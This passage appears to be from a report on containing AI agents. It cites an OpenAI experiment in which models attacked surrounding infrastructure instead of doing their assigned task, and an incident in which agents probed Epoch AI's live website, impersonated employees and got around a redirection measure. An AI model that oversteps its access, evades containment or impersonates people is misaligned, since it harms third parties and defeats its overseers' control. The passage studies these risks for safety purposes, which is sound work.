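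OpenAI has also tried to make its models less likely to probe the restrictions placed on them. *Path to Astra* describes an experiment that tempted models to attack surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI modelled the experiment on its own incident, and a different temptation might still lead Astra to attack, so good results in such tests aren't a reason to relax the sandbox.

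It is also hard to know whether containment is working. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what models can do. An AI Incident Database entry dated October 20 suggests that the problem continued after the summer. Trajectory Labs, a testing organisation, gave agents an impossible task, and they probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated employees to ask for information about the test. In a later, unapproved test, agents got around a measure meant to redirect them and reached the site again. Epoch AI reported that they accessed no confidential information. It isn't clear whether any developer's commitments covered these tests, but checking that the task had a solution might have prevented the first incident.
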